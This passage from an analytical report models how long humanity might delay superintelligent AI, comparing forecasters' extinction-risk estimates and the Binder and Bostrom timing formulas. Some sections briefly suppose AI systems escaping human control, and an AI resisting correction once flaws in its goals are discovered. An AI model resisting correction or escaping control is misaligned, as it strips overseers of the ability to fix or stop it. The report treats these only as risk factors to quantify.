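The AI share belongs in p0, but most forecasts understate p0 because they include the possibility that nobody builds advanced AI. Hadshar reports a survey, run after the tournament, that partly avoids this problem by asking participants to assume that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. On that assumption, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median AI specialist at 6%.

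With these figures for p0, each group's own non-AI hazard for δ, and a rate of risk reduction r of 10%, the delay is 25 years for the superforecasters, 27 for the experts and 26 for Ord. The delays are almost the same even though the three sources' estimates of both risks differ about tenfold. This is because, when δ is much smaller than r, the delay depends mainly on the ratio of p0 to δ, which is between 125 and 150 for all three.

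Taking the AI risk and the background hazard from different sources can be badly misleading. Combining the superforecasters' 1% for AI with Stern's 0.1% for everything else gives a delay of about five weeks, while combining Ord's 10% for AI with the superforecasters' background hazard gives 48 years. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so someone who trusts a group's estimate of one risk should normally use that group's estimate of the other.

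### Where the disagreement lies

The estimates largely agree about nuclear war but differ widely about almost everything else, which the totals don't show. The next table converts the estimates for individual causes to yearly hazards. Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe and the others are for extinction.

| Cause | Ord | Sandberg and Bostrom | Tournament superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
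| Nuclear war | 0.0010% | 0.011% | 0.00095% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.034% | 0.022% | 0.00013% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | Part of "other" | 0.056% | No estimate |
| Climate change | 0.0010% | No estimate | No estimate |
| "Other" human-made dangers | 0.020% | No estimate | No estimate |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 0.034% | No estimate | No estimate |

Ord and the superforecasters give almost the same estimate for nuclear war, but his estimate for engineered pathogens is more than 250 times theirs. Hadshar notes that the tournament left extinction from pathogens out of its main rounds because funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Participants answered that question once, in the later survey, without the months of debate they gave to AI and nuclear war.

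The superforecasters' estimates for individual causes also don't add up to their total. Nuclear war and engineered pathogens come to about 0.001% a year, but subtracting AI from the total leaves 0.008%. The forecasters estimated the total separately, so the difference could come from dangers the tournament did not list. It could also result from combining medians, or from people's difficulty with very small probabilities.

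### How researchers produce these numbers

The simplest method is to ask people who have studied the subject. Sandberg and Bostrom, who ran such a survey, advise readers to take their results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they expected several biases. For example, people tend to give a danger a higher total probability when they consider its parts separately than when they consider it as a whole.

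The format of the question can matter far more than that. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to give the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in a million, their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower than when it asked for percentages. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, because experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a tenfold effect would be as large as the gap between Ord's estimate and the superforecasters' estimate.

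A tournament gives forecasters more time, debate and money, but nobody can pay them for accuracy about 2100. For questions beyond 2030, this one used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will forecast. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction. For example, the top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. This would be a reason to trust the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting their colleagues' opinions were also good at predicting the distant future. However, Hadshar explains that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

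Historical frequencies give good estimates of the extinction risk from asteroids but not from weapons. Applying the survival formula to 81 years of nuclear weapons excludes only extinction rates above 2.8% a year, at which humanity would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long. The chance of surviving those years would have been 92% at a hazard of 0.1% a year and 99% at 0.01%, so humanity's survival is only weak evidence for the lower rate. Researchers can also extrapolate from smaller disasters. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and epidemics after European contact killed an estimated 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas. But a curve fitted to events like these may not give the right probability for one that leaves no survivors.

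The remaining method is to model a chain of causes and multiply the probabilities of the steps. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, combined a published estimate of the yearly chance of nuclear war with an estimate of how much such a war would reduce humanity's potential. For the second estimate, he surveyed 31 researchers and received seven replies, including his own. He got an expected loss of 0.29% of humanity's potential per year. Anders Sandberg adapted the same model and got 0.051%. Such a model makes the assumptions easier to see and dispute, but the decisive step, estimating the damage to humanity's potential, still depends on a handful of opinions.

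### The gap between experts and superforecasters

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the experts and superforecasters still disagreed after four months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, and that neither group had materially changed the other's views.

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI (3% against 0.38%) and seven times for nuclear war (0.55% against 0.074%). These ratios are almost equal, although the Forecasting Research Institute describes the two groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. Ratios matter more for a timing model because multiplying δ by a given factor changes the delay by roughly the same number of years whatever the starting value.

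Selection may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where extinction risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts were also much more likely to drop out (51% against 19%), so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction risk. Superforecasters, for their part, earned their reputation on questions about the next two years, mostly in politics and economics, where assuming that little will change often works.

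The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in 2025, covers the first short-run questions with known answers, 38 of the tournament's 172. Experts answering questions in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, so these results don't show which group to trust. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat a simple rule of predicting either no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

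Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. This is some reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, but it is weak evidence about their estimates for nuclear war or pathogens. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture than actually occurred.

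Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction, so the check gives no reason to prefer either 0.04% or 0.008% a year. Participants last revised their long-run forecasts in October 2022, and the check did not update them.

A more recent survey by the same institute covers disasters far smaller than extinction. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, experts estimated that AI capabilities could raise the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. These percentages can't serve as δ, since humanity would survive almost any epidemic. But if AI does raise the risk fivefold, then part of the risk from pathogens depends on AI, and subtracting a separate "AI" category would not remove that part.

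### How hard is it to kill everyone?

Sceptics think most of these estimates are far too high. In the tournament, extinction meant a fall to fewer than 5,000 people, so a catastrophe would have to kill all but one in 1.6 million of the world's roughly eight billion people. If 99.9% of humanity died, eight million people would remain. A pandemic would have to reach remote islands and isolated communities and kill nearly everyone it infected, while people tried to protect themselves.

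The philosopher David Thorstad argues, in a series of essays on exaggerated risks, that several prominent estimates lack adequate support. *Extinction of the human species* cites his argument that Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. The climate figure hardly affects δ, because it contributes only about 0.001% a year to Ord's total. The pandemic figure matters much more, and specialists have published much lower estimates. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie put the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe from biological warfare and terrorism at 0.00019%, close to the superforecasters' figure for engineered pathogens. In a response to Ord, James Fodor put the probability of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002% over a century. Ord's figure of 1 in 30 is more than 16,000 times higher.

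Fodor adds that nobody should take his estimates very seriously, because there isn't enough information to make sensible ones. That caution applies to low estimates as much as high ones. Suppose a detailed model estimates a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important and the true risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

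Past disasters may also understate the danger. Advances in biology are making dangerous pathogens cheaper and easier to make, which could put one within reach of small groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to kill everyone except its own members, tried to use anthrax as a weapon. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. They argued that these bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, so they might destroy food supplies as well as infect people. Disasters can also combine, for example if a pandemic strikes a population already weakened by famine after a nuclear war. However, according to the same review, it would be very hard for even several disasters together to cause extinction.

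The sceptical case is strongest against high estimates for named causes, but much of Ord's figure comes from unnamed ones. If his estimate for engineered pandemics fell to zero, the other non-AI causes would still add up to 0.057% a year, almost all of it from "other" and unforeseen dangers. Nobody can examine how an unknown technology would kill everyone. The argument for including this risk is that humans invented the most destructive weapons recently and are likely to invent more. That is a reason to put the risk above zero, but not a way to tell whether 1 in 30 per century is a better estimate than 1 in 300.

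### From nuclear war to extinction

Estimates for nuclear war best show how much the risk depends on the definition of the event, because the same groups made estimates for several levels of severity.

| Outcome of nuclear war | Source | Chance by 2100 | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million dead | Sandberg and Bostrom | 30% | 0.39% |
| At least 1 billion dead | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10% | 0.11% |
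| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | Tournament superforecasters | 4% | 0.052% |
| Extinction | Sandberg and Bostrom | 1% | 0.011% |
| Fewer than 5,000 survivors | Tournament experts | 0.55% | 0.0071% |
| Fewer than 5,000 survivors | Tournament superforecasters | 0.074% | 0.00095% |

In the conference survey, the yearly hazard of a war with a million deaths is about 35 times that of extinction. The superforecasters put the yearly hazard of a war that kills a tenth of humanity at 55 times that of a war that kills almost everyone. Using the probability of a major nuclear war as δ would therefore overstate the extinction hazard many times over.

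Physical research also suggests that a nuclear war could cause mass death without causing extinction. The main danger is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail. One group of scientists estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people this way, which would leave around three billion survivors. Another group predicts less smoke and a milder effect.

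The survivors' fate is the most uncertain step, and it matters because Binder's model counts a permanent collapse as a failure, just like extinction. Benjamin Todd, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war at 0.3% or more over the next century, or at least 0.003% a year. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave 0.005% per century for either extinction or a collapse without recovery, or 0.00005% a year. Denkenberger's figure of 0.29% a year is almost 6,000 times higher than theirs, but it also includes partial losses, such as a war after which civilisation recovers with worse values or institutions. A model that treats all good outcomes as equal leaves out those losses, but someone who thinks they are permanent could reasonably include them in δ in proportion to their size.

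Under Binder's goal, δ excludes any disaster from which humanity fully recovers, however many people it kills. Such a disaster could still affect the timing by interrupting safety research or destroying the institutions that made a careful transition possible.

### A range for the non-AI hazard

A reasonable range for human-made hazard without AI is 0.01% to 0.1% a year. The lower end starts from the superforecasters' 0.008%, which covers extinction but not permanent collapse. Their forecasts also imply a yearly hazard of 0.094% for non-AI disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity. If one in forty of the disasters that left survivors led to permanent collapse, this would add 0.002% and bring the total to 0.01%. If one in ten did, the total would be about 0.017%.

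The upper end is Ord's 0.08–0.09%, rounded up. His figure already includes permanent collapse, dystopia and unforeseen technologies. A middle value is 0.03%, which is about three times the lower end and a third of the upper end, and close to the tournament experts' 0.04%. Natural risks make almost no difference to any of these numbers.

The range leaves out some published figures. Adding only the superforecasters' estimates for nuclear war and engineered pathogens would give 0.001%, but that sum omits all other human-made dangers and permanent collapses. The conference survey's 0.17% comes from an informal poll, and nanotechnology weapons and accidents account for about a third of it. Without them, it falls to 0.11%, just above the range.

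These estimates are averages over most of a century, but the risk from a delay of twenty or thirty years depends on the hazard in the near future. The superforecasters' near-term hazard is close to their century average. They gave a 0.3% chance of extinction from all causes by 2050, including 0.03% from AI, which implies a non-AI hazard of just under 0.01% a year. Ord and the conference participants gave no comparable breakdown by date. If they expect most of the danger to come from technologies that don't exist yet, their estimates imply a below-average hazard for the next few decades.

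The base case's 0.1% is therefore at the top of the range. It is also slightly above the superforecasters' estimate of the hazard from non-AI disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity, so by their forecasts it would be correct only if nearly every such disaster were permanent.

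## What is the risk of a world that does not build advanced AI?

For any future year, the background hazard δ is the risk humanity would face if it postponed superintelligent AI until then. Forecasters usually estimate instead how likely each danger is to end humanity in the world they expect. Subtracting the AI risk from their total gives δ only if postponing AI would leave every other risk unchanged.

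Forecasts of non-AI risk can differ widely from the risk in a world that does not build advanced AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that the mean estimate on Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Spread evenly over 74 years, the remaining risk is 0.028% a year. But the median Metaculus forecast also had transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, arriving in 2032. If the forecasters believed that its arrival would end all other dangers, for better or worse, the whole non-AI risk would have to come before 2032, at about 0.35% a year. Few of them probably hold such an extreme view, but the published numbers are consistent with both the lower annual rate and one twelve times as high.

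An estimate of δ therefore needs four corrections, for the AI systems already in use, the side effects of enforcing a delay, the progress of other technologies in the meantime, and the dangers that would remain even after a successful transition.

### AI systems already in use

Postponing superintelligence does not remove the AI that companies have already released. People can misuse it, and armies already use AI to identify targets and steer drones, as Growiec and Prettner note. If AI raised the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens fivefold, as experts thought it could for ordinary epidemics, Ord's estimate would rise from 0.034% to 0.17% a year, which is more than the entire hazard in the base case. The superforecasters' estimate would still be below 0.001%. Both estimates may already include some help from AI, in which case multiplying by five counts it twice. δ could also be too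 low if forecasters classify AI-assisted pandemics as AI risk, because subtracting AI risk then leaves them out of δ, even though existing systems would still pose that danger throughout the delay.

Existing systems could also escape human control. Gan considers this risk during the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Gan assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of a permanent loss of control. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, which has published proposals for slowing AI development. Gan's calculations from them describe a scenario rather than provide an estimate.

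Suppose the lab pauses for 12 months at the start of this period, and safety research achieves nothing. The lab's current model creates a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so keeping it in use for a year adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard. Meanwhile, the lab's computing power quadruples. When development resumes, the lab passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which reduces the hazard accumulated there by 0.201. Overall, the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points.

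A pause removes about the same amount of risk whenever it begins, but a later pause adds more, because stronger models are more dangerous to keep in use. The two amounts are equal for a pause that begins at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the total risk. Even with the safety progress that Gan assumes in his main scenario, the last model before the end of the period has a state hazard of about 0.60 a month. Pausing at that model for one month would carry more than a 40% chance of catastrophe.

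If safety research works, pausing stays worthwhile for longer. Ignoring growth in computing power, Gan finds that another month of pausing stops being worthwhile after 14.8 to 16.7 months, depending on how much computing power the lab gives to safety research during the pause.

The method of delay also matters. Instead of pausing, the lab could limit the computing power for capability research so that the same development takes 30 months. If safety research again achieves nothing, this raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because the lab spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones. The early pause does better only because computing power keeps growing and because Gan assumes that advancing twice as fast creates exactly twice the hazard per month. With no growth in computing power, a pause without safety progress would add 0.0282. If faster progress were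 more dangerous than he assumes, catching up after the pause could also add risk.

A hazard of 2.82% a year is 28 times the base case's δ, but it comes from a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 10% in the base case. Scaling Gan's hazards down to match that 10% leaves about 0.21% a year from the AI model in use. Adding this raises δ to 0.31% and cuts the recommended delay from 23 years to 12. The calculation is rough because it keeps the extra hazard constant, although safety research would presumably reduce it. It also applies to a world that stops only after automating software engineering. In Gan's model, stopping earlier would leave weaker and safer systems in use.

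### Enforcing the delay

Gan assumes that the lab obeys the rules, but in practice somebody would have to check. He cites research suggesting that inspectors could detect large concentrations of computing power and tell training from ordinary use, but it is harder to distinguish safety research from research that makes AI more capable. Governments could easily disagree about whether a rival was complying, and a government that suspected secret training might threaten or attack the data centres involved. An authority strong enough to stop training everywhere could also abuse its power, and a permanent tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe.

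These dangers probably grow with the length of the delay. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, warns that cheaper hardware would allow more and more groups to build superintelligence. In the worst case, anyone could do it on a personal computer. Preventing that would take far more intrusive surveillance than watching a few large companies. Another risk of waiting is that, with more groups able to build superintelligence, a careless one is more likely to build it first.

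Enforcement could lower other risks too. McAleese argues that great powers can coordinate on dangerous technologies more easily when they have good relations than when they are at war or distrust each other. Governments that had learned to inspect each other's data centres might find it easier to agree on nuclear weapons or biological research.

The size of these effects is guesswork, but estimates for nuclear war give a sense of scale. On Ord's figures, an agreement that ended the risk of nuclear war would lower the annual hazard δ by only 0.001 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in that risk would add 0.009 points. On the higher figure from the 2008 conference survey, a tenfold increase would add about 0.1 points, as much as the entire hazard in the base case. If Ord's estimates are right, cooperation would do little to lower δ unless it also covered engineered pathogens and technologies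 not yet invented.

### Other technologies keep advancing

McAleese uses Ord's estimates to calculate how a delay would shift risk from AI to other causes. He guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. State risks such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids add about 0.003% a year. If these were the only other dangers, a year's delay would prevent about 300 times as much risk as it added, and a 1,000-year delay would add only about 3%.

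New technologies such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology are a much larger danger. McAleese treats them as step risks and estimates their combined risk at about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. He concludes that building superintelligence sooner might reduce total risk if these technologies are more dangerous than AI, or if the danger from them is growing.

But comparing the two totals can't settle when to build advanced AI, because that depends on how much a year's delay changes each risk. A risk of 8% per century is less than 0.1% a year, while McAleese expects a year of safety research to reduce the risk from AI by one percentage point. With his numbers, and the 8% spread evenly, humanity should wait the full 50 years that he thinks the problem would take to solve. That gives about a 96% chance of a good outcome, compared with 50% for making the transition now. He also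 sets the break-even hazard too low. He would speed up AI if each year of waiting added more than about 1% to other risks, but when the transition itself has a 50% chance of failure, the break-even is 2%, because half of the futures destroyed by a background catastrophe would have been lost in the transition anyway.

Spreading the 8% evenly leaves out when each technology arrives. Suppose that, on top of the base case's hazard, a new technology has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe when it first appears, and that a safe superintelligence would prevent this. Humanity can make the transition to superintelligence just before the technology appears, or it can accept the 2% risk and make the transition in year 23 as before.

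| Year the technology appears | Chance of a good outcome if humanity crosses just before | Chance if it accepts the 2% and crosses in year 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| 20 | 96.7% | 94.8% |

Crossing first is better only if the technology appears after about year 8. If it appears sooner, losing those years of safety research adds more risk than crossing first avoids. McAleese raises the same problem with any plan to speed up superintelligence so that it arrives before other threats.

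He prefers differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If governments delayed the other dangerous technologies along with AI, only the state risks would remain in δ. His division of Ord's figures implies that δ would fall from about 0.09% to 0.003% a year. With the base case's other inputs unchanged, the recommended delay would rise from 24 years to 58. This overstates the benefit because he attributes the whole risk from engineered pandemics to future technology. Biologists can already modify pathogens, so part of that risk would continue during a freeze.

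### Growth and spending on safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in the December 2024 version of their paper that stopping all technological progress would not be the safest choice. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, so if progress stops for ever at a level with a positive hazard, catastrophe is eventually certain. The cumulative risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up across levels. Faster progress shortens the time at every level, so it improves humanity's long-run chances if advanced technology eventually becomes safe.

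A second model adds spending on safety. The hazard is

δ = c · A^α · x^β

where c is a constant, A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep for themselves instead of giving it up for safety. In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling A doubles the hazard if x stays the same. But if people hold their consumption constant and spend all the extra output on safety, x halves, which divides the hazard by four, so overall the hazard falls by half.

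At first, people want the extra consumption more than the safety. As they become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve", similar to one economists have proposed for pollution. With 2% growth, the simulated hazard is 0.1% today, rises by 2% a year for about 25 years to roughly 0.165%, and then declines slowly. The 0.1% is an input taken from the *Stern Review*, so the simulation doesn't independently support it.

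The recommended delay in the base case is 23 years. It falls to 19 years if δ rises by 2% a year and increases to 29 if δ falls by 2% a year. Whether δ rises or falls over the next few decades therefore affects the recommended delay, but much less than a tenfold disagreement about δ's current level does.

The eventual decline is the least certain part of the model. It happens only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough and governments respond sensibly to the danger. *Summary*, a forum post about a paper by Thorstad, reports his objection to Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, in which consumption created the risk. Thorstad thinks technology is the more plausible source of the worst dangers. In the 2024 model, the hazard rises with technology, which its authors believe answers his objection. The change doesn't address another worry they acknowledge, that real governments may spend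 far too little on safety.

Readers of earlier work on the model have also questioned whether stopping would be so dangerous. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader expects that the hazard would drop almost to zero if growth halted for 1,000 years, because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. Another, in *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, suggests that if the risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high, stagnation might be better than going through it. Ord's figures give both objections some support, since most of his non-AI risk comes from technologies that are new or still unknown. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that complete stagnation is the safest path when the danger comes from developing technologies rather than from having them.

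In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive". This claim is about technology as a whole, so it doesn't show that delaying AI alone would raise the risk. In the 2024 version, they warn that their results don't cover speeding up some technologies without the rest. Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain in their model, but a delay of a few decades doesn't. The model does suggest that waiting has an indirect drawback. If AI would have made people much richer, postponing it also postpones the time when they are willing to pay for more safety.

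### Dangers that would remain after the crossing

Any yearly hazard δ1 that remains after a successful crossing should be subtracted from δ, because humanity would face it with or without a delay. Growiec and Prettner note that if δ1 is constant, humanity is certain to die out eventually, with an expected remaining lifespan of 1/δ1 years. The chance of surviving forever is then zero whatever we do, so we instead maximise the chance of surviving until some fixed date T.

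To reach T after crossing at time t, humanity must avoid a background catastrophe for t years, survive the crossing, and then survive the remaining T − t years at the lower hazard:

W(t) = exp(−δt) · (1 − p(t)) · exp(−δ1(T − t))

The factor exp(−δ1T) is the same for every crossing date, which leaves Binder's formula with δ − δ1 in place of δ. The threshold risk becomes

p* = (δ − δ1) / (δ − δ1 + r)

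If half of the base case's hazard would remain after the transition, the threshold falls from 0.99% to 0.50% and the recommended delay rises from 23 years to 30. If nine-tenths would remain, the recommended delay is 46 years. If the transition removes no danger, someone who cares only about surviving until T should never go through with it. Maximising expected lifespan instead gives almost the same rule when the transition risk is small, with δ1/(1 − p) in place of δ1.

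McAleese assumes that δ1 is zero, because a superintelligence that shares human goals would be powerful enough to eliminate every other risk. But the AI could become dangerous later. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that starts with good goals but resists correction when people discover a mistake in them, or whose goals change as it improves itself. If the AI's design at launch determines whether this will happen, the probability belongs in p, even if the catastrophe comes much later. If the danger recurs every year that the AI operates, it belongs in δ1. A yearly risk of 0.05% from later failures would halve the loss from waiting in the base case, even if the AI removed every other danger.

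Preparation might lower δ1 as well as p, and over a long horizon the reduction in δ1 could matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose one more year of work before the crossing reduces δ1 from 0.050% to 0.049%. Over the following 1,000 years, that change lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01, while the year of waiting adds only 0.0005.

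## What changes if waiting is charged with individual deaths?

The estimates of δ so far put the risk of existential catastrophe from a year of waiting at roughly 0.01% to 0.1%. But about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and a superintelligence that greatly improved medicine might save many of them. Binder's model leaves out these deaths, while in Bostrom's they are the main harm from delay. Bostrom's model is person-affecting, meaning that it counts only the interests of people who exist now.

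### The basic model

The goal is to maximise the average number of years that people alive today have left. Before the launch, they die at a yearly rate m0. The rate drops to m1 if the launch succeeds, and everyone dies at once if it fails.

Worldwide, life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom rounds the average remaining life to 40 years. That implies a constant death rate of m0 = 1/40, or 2.5% a year. For m1, he assumes that rejuvenation treatments would give everyone the mortality of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is 0.05% to 0.08% a year. At a constant rate of about 0.07% a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average, so m1 = 1/1,400.

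He first compares launching now with never launching. Launching now gives an average of (1 − p0) × 1,400 more years of life, and never launching gives 40, so launching now is better at any risk below 97%. Waiting may be better than either option, so this doesn't mean that people should accept a 97% risk.

If the launch happens after t years, the expected remaining life is

E(t) = [1 − exp(−m0t)]/m0 + exp(−m0t) · (1 − p(t))/m1

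The first term counts the years that people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Differentiating shows that waiting a little longer pays as long as

rp + m1 > m0(1 − p)

On the left are the gain from preparation and a small credit for the time people live while they wait. On the right is the loss from ordinary deaths, counting only people who would have survived the launch. When the two sides are equal, the threshold risk and the optimal delay are

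p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

These are Binder's formulas with m0 in place of δ, apart from the small term m1. This substitution makes the hazard of waiting 25 times as large as in the base case. With r at 10%, as in the base case, the threshold rises from 1% to 19%. The starting risk of 10% is below that, so the recommended delay falls from 23 years to zero.

### Nine years or sixty-four

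A higher starting risk gives a positive delay on both views. Suppose launching today carries a 50% risk and preparation lowers it by 5% a year, so r = −ln(0.95) = 0.0513. The person-affecting threshold is 0.0243/0.0763, or 32%, and the risk takes 8.8 years to fall that far. If the only goal is humanity's survival and δ is 0.1%, the threshold is 1.9% and the delay is 64 years.

| Delay in years | People alive today who survive until launch | Transition risk | People alive today who can expect to benefit | Their average remaining life in years | Humanity's chance of a good outcome |
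|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 700 | 50% |
| 8.8 | 80% | 32% | 55% | 774 | 68% |
| 64 | 20% | 1.9% | 20% | 312 | 92% |

A launch after 64 years would be nearly safe, but four out of five people alive today would have died by then. Launching after nine years would leave humanity with a 32% chance of extinction, mainly to save people who would otherwise die in the following decades. Better estimates of the hazards can't resolve this conflict, because the two columns on the right measure different goals.

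Once ordinary deaths count, the background hazard has little effect on how long to delay. Adding the base case's full background hazard (δ = 0.1%) to m0 shortens the delay only from 8.8 years to 8.3.

The speed of safety progress has a less obvious effect. The next table keeps the starting risk at 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Delay if deaths count, in years | Risk at launch | Delay if only survival counts, in years |
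|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 50% | 170 |
| 5% | 8.8 | 32% | 64 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 19% | 38 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 3.4% | 8.4 |

The longest delays come when safety improves at a moderate speed, because very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths during the wait, while very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. The exception is when the starting risk is so high that even slow progress is worth waiting for. For example, with a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives a delay of 31.4 years. Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for this case, which a reader identified as a misprint.

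### Is 2.5% the right death rate?

Bostrom's two mortality figures, 170,000 deaths a day and a constant 2.5% a year, imply different death rates. The daily figure comes to about 62 million deaths a year in a population of roughly 8.2 billion, or 0.76%, less than a third of 2.5%. Both figures can be correct because the chance of dying rises steeply with age, and most people alive today are young enough to face a low risk now and a much higher one decades later. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average remaining life but assumes far too many deaths in the next few years, which are the years that matter when deciding on a short delay.

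Putting 0.76% into the formula gives a threshold of 12% and a delay of about 28 years instead of 8.8. Bostrom doesn't make this calculation, and it overcorrects because it holds the death rate at 0.76%, which would give people alive today another 132 years on average. The model follows those people as they age, and in 28 years, when all of them are at least 28, their death rate will be well above 0.76%.

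A better calculation lets the death rate rise over time. The threshold formula still works if m0 is the death rate at launch among the people alive today. Suppose this rate starts at 0.76% and grows by about 3.7% a year, which again gives an average remaining life of 40 years. The best delay is then about 17 years, and the launch carries a risk of 21%. The real mortality curve has a different shape, so 17 years is approximate, but the result suggests that assuming a constant rate makes the recommended delay much too short.

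Waiting 28 years would be right in one case, where new decision-makers reconsider the launch every year and each time count everyone then alive. Newborns keep replacing the old, so the group's death rate stays low. With a world death rate fixed at 0.76%, the decision-makers would keep postponing until the risk reached 12%, in year 28. Under the person-affecting view, it can therefore be best to plan a launch for year 17 and then, when year 17 comes, to wait longer, because the people counted have changed.

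The 40-year figure is also rough. Life expectancy at birth includes deaths in childhood, so people who have reached 30 can expect to live beyond 73. If the average remaining life were 45 years, the original formula would give a delay of 10.4 years instead of 8.8.

### How long people would live after a successful launch

The 1,400-year lifespan matters much less than the death rate before the launch, though it sounds like the most speculative input. Halving it to 700 years lengthens the delay from 8.8 years to 9.4, and assuming immortality shortens it to 8.2. A ten-year gap between the launch and the first treatments would also make little difference, since the gap would follow the launch whenever it happened. The result changes much only if the gain in lifespan is small. For example, if a successful launch left people with 60 more years to live instead of 40, the delay would be 30 years.

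### Life extension without superintelligence

If ordinary medicine made people live longer, it would make sense to wait longer for a safer launch. Halving m0 raises the delay in the example from 8.8 years to 19, and cutting it by 90% raises it to 53. Bostrom points out that the treatments don't have to exist yet. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would lead to about as many deaths as a delay of less than ten years does now. If medicine alone reduced mortality to m1, a launch that carried any risk would never be worthwhile under the basic model, because success would no longer extend anyone's life.

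One reader complained in the online discussion that the paper treats such advances as a side case and gives no probability for them. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would justify a longer delay. He noted that technical progress in the former has been slow and that very few people have signed up to be frozen.

### Discounting and risk aversion

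Someone who cares less about the distant future has less reason to hurry towards a life of 1,400 years. Discounting future years at 3% a year lengthens the delay in the example from 8.8 years to 15. But discounting has the opposite effect if a successful launch also makes life much better, because an impatient person wants those better years soon. At the same discount rate, the delay falls to 5.7 years if life after the launch is twice as good and to about five months if it is ten times as good.

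The basic model also gives the thousandth year of life the same value as the fiftieth. But few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. Bostrom allows for this with a utility function in which extra years count for less and less, using a typical value from health economics. This lengthens the delay from 6.7 years to 8.4 when risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, future years are discounted at 3%, and life after the launch is twice as good.

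### People of different ages want different dates

Death rates vary widely around the average. Someone with ten years left faces a yearly death rate of about 10%. Their threshold in the example is 66%, so they would want to launch today at a 50% risk. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the mortality rate that the model assumes after the launch, so they lose almost nothing by waiting a few years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the recommended delay is even shorter.

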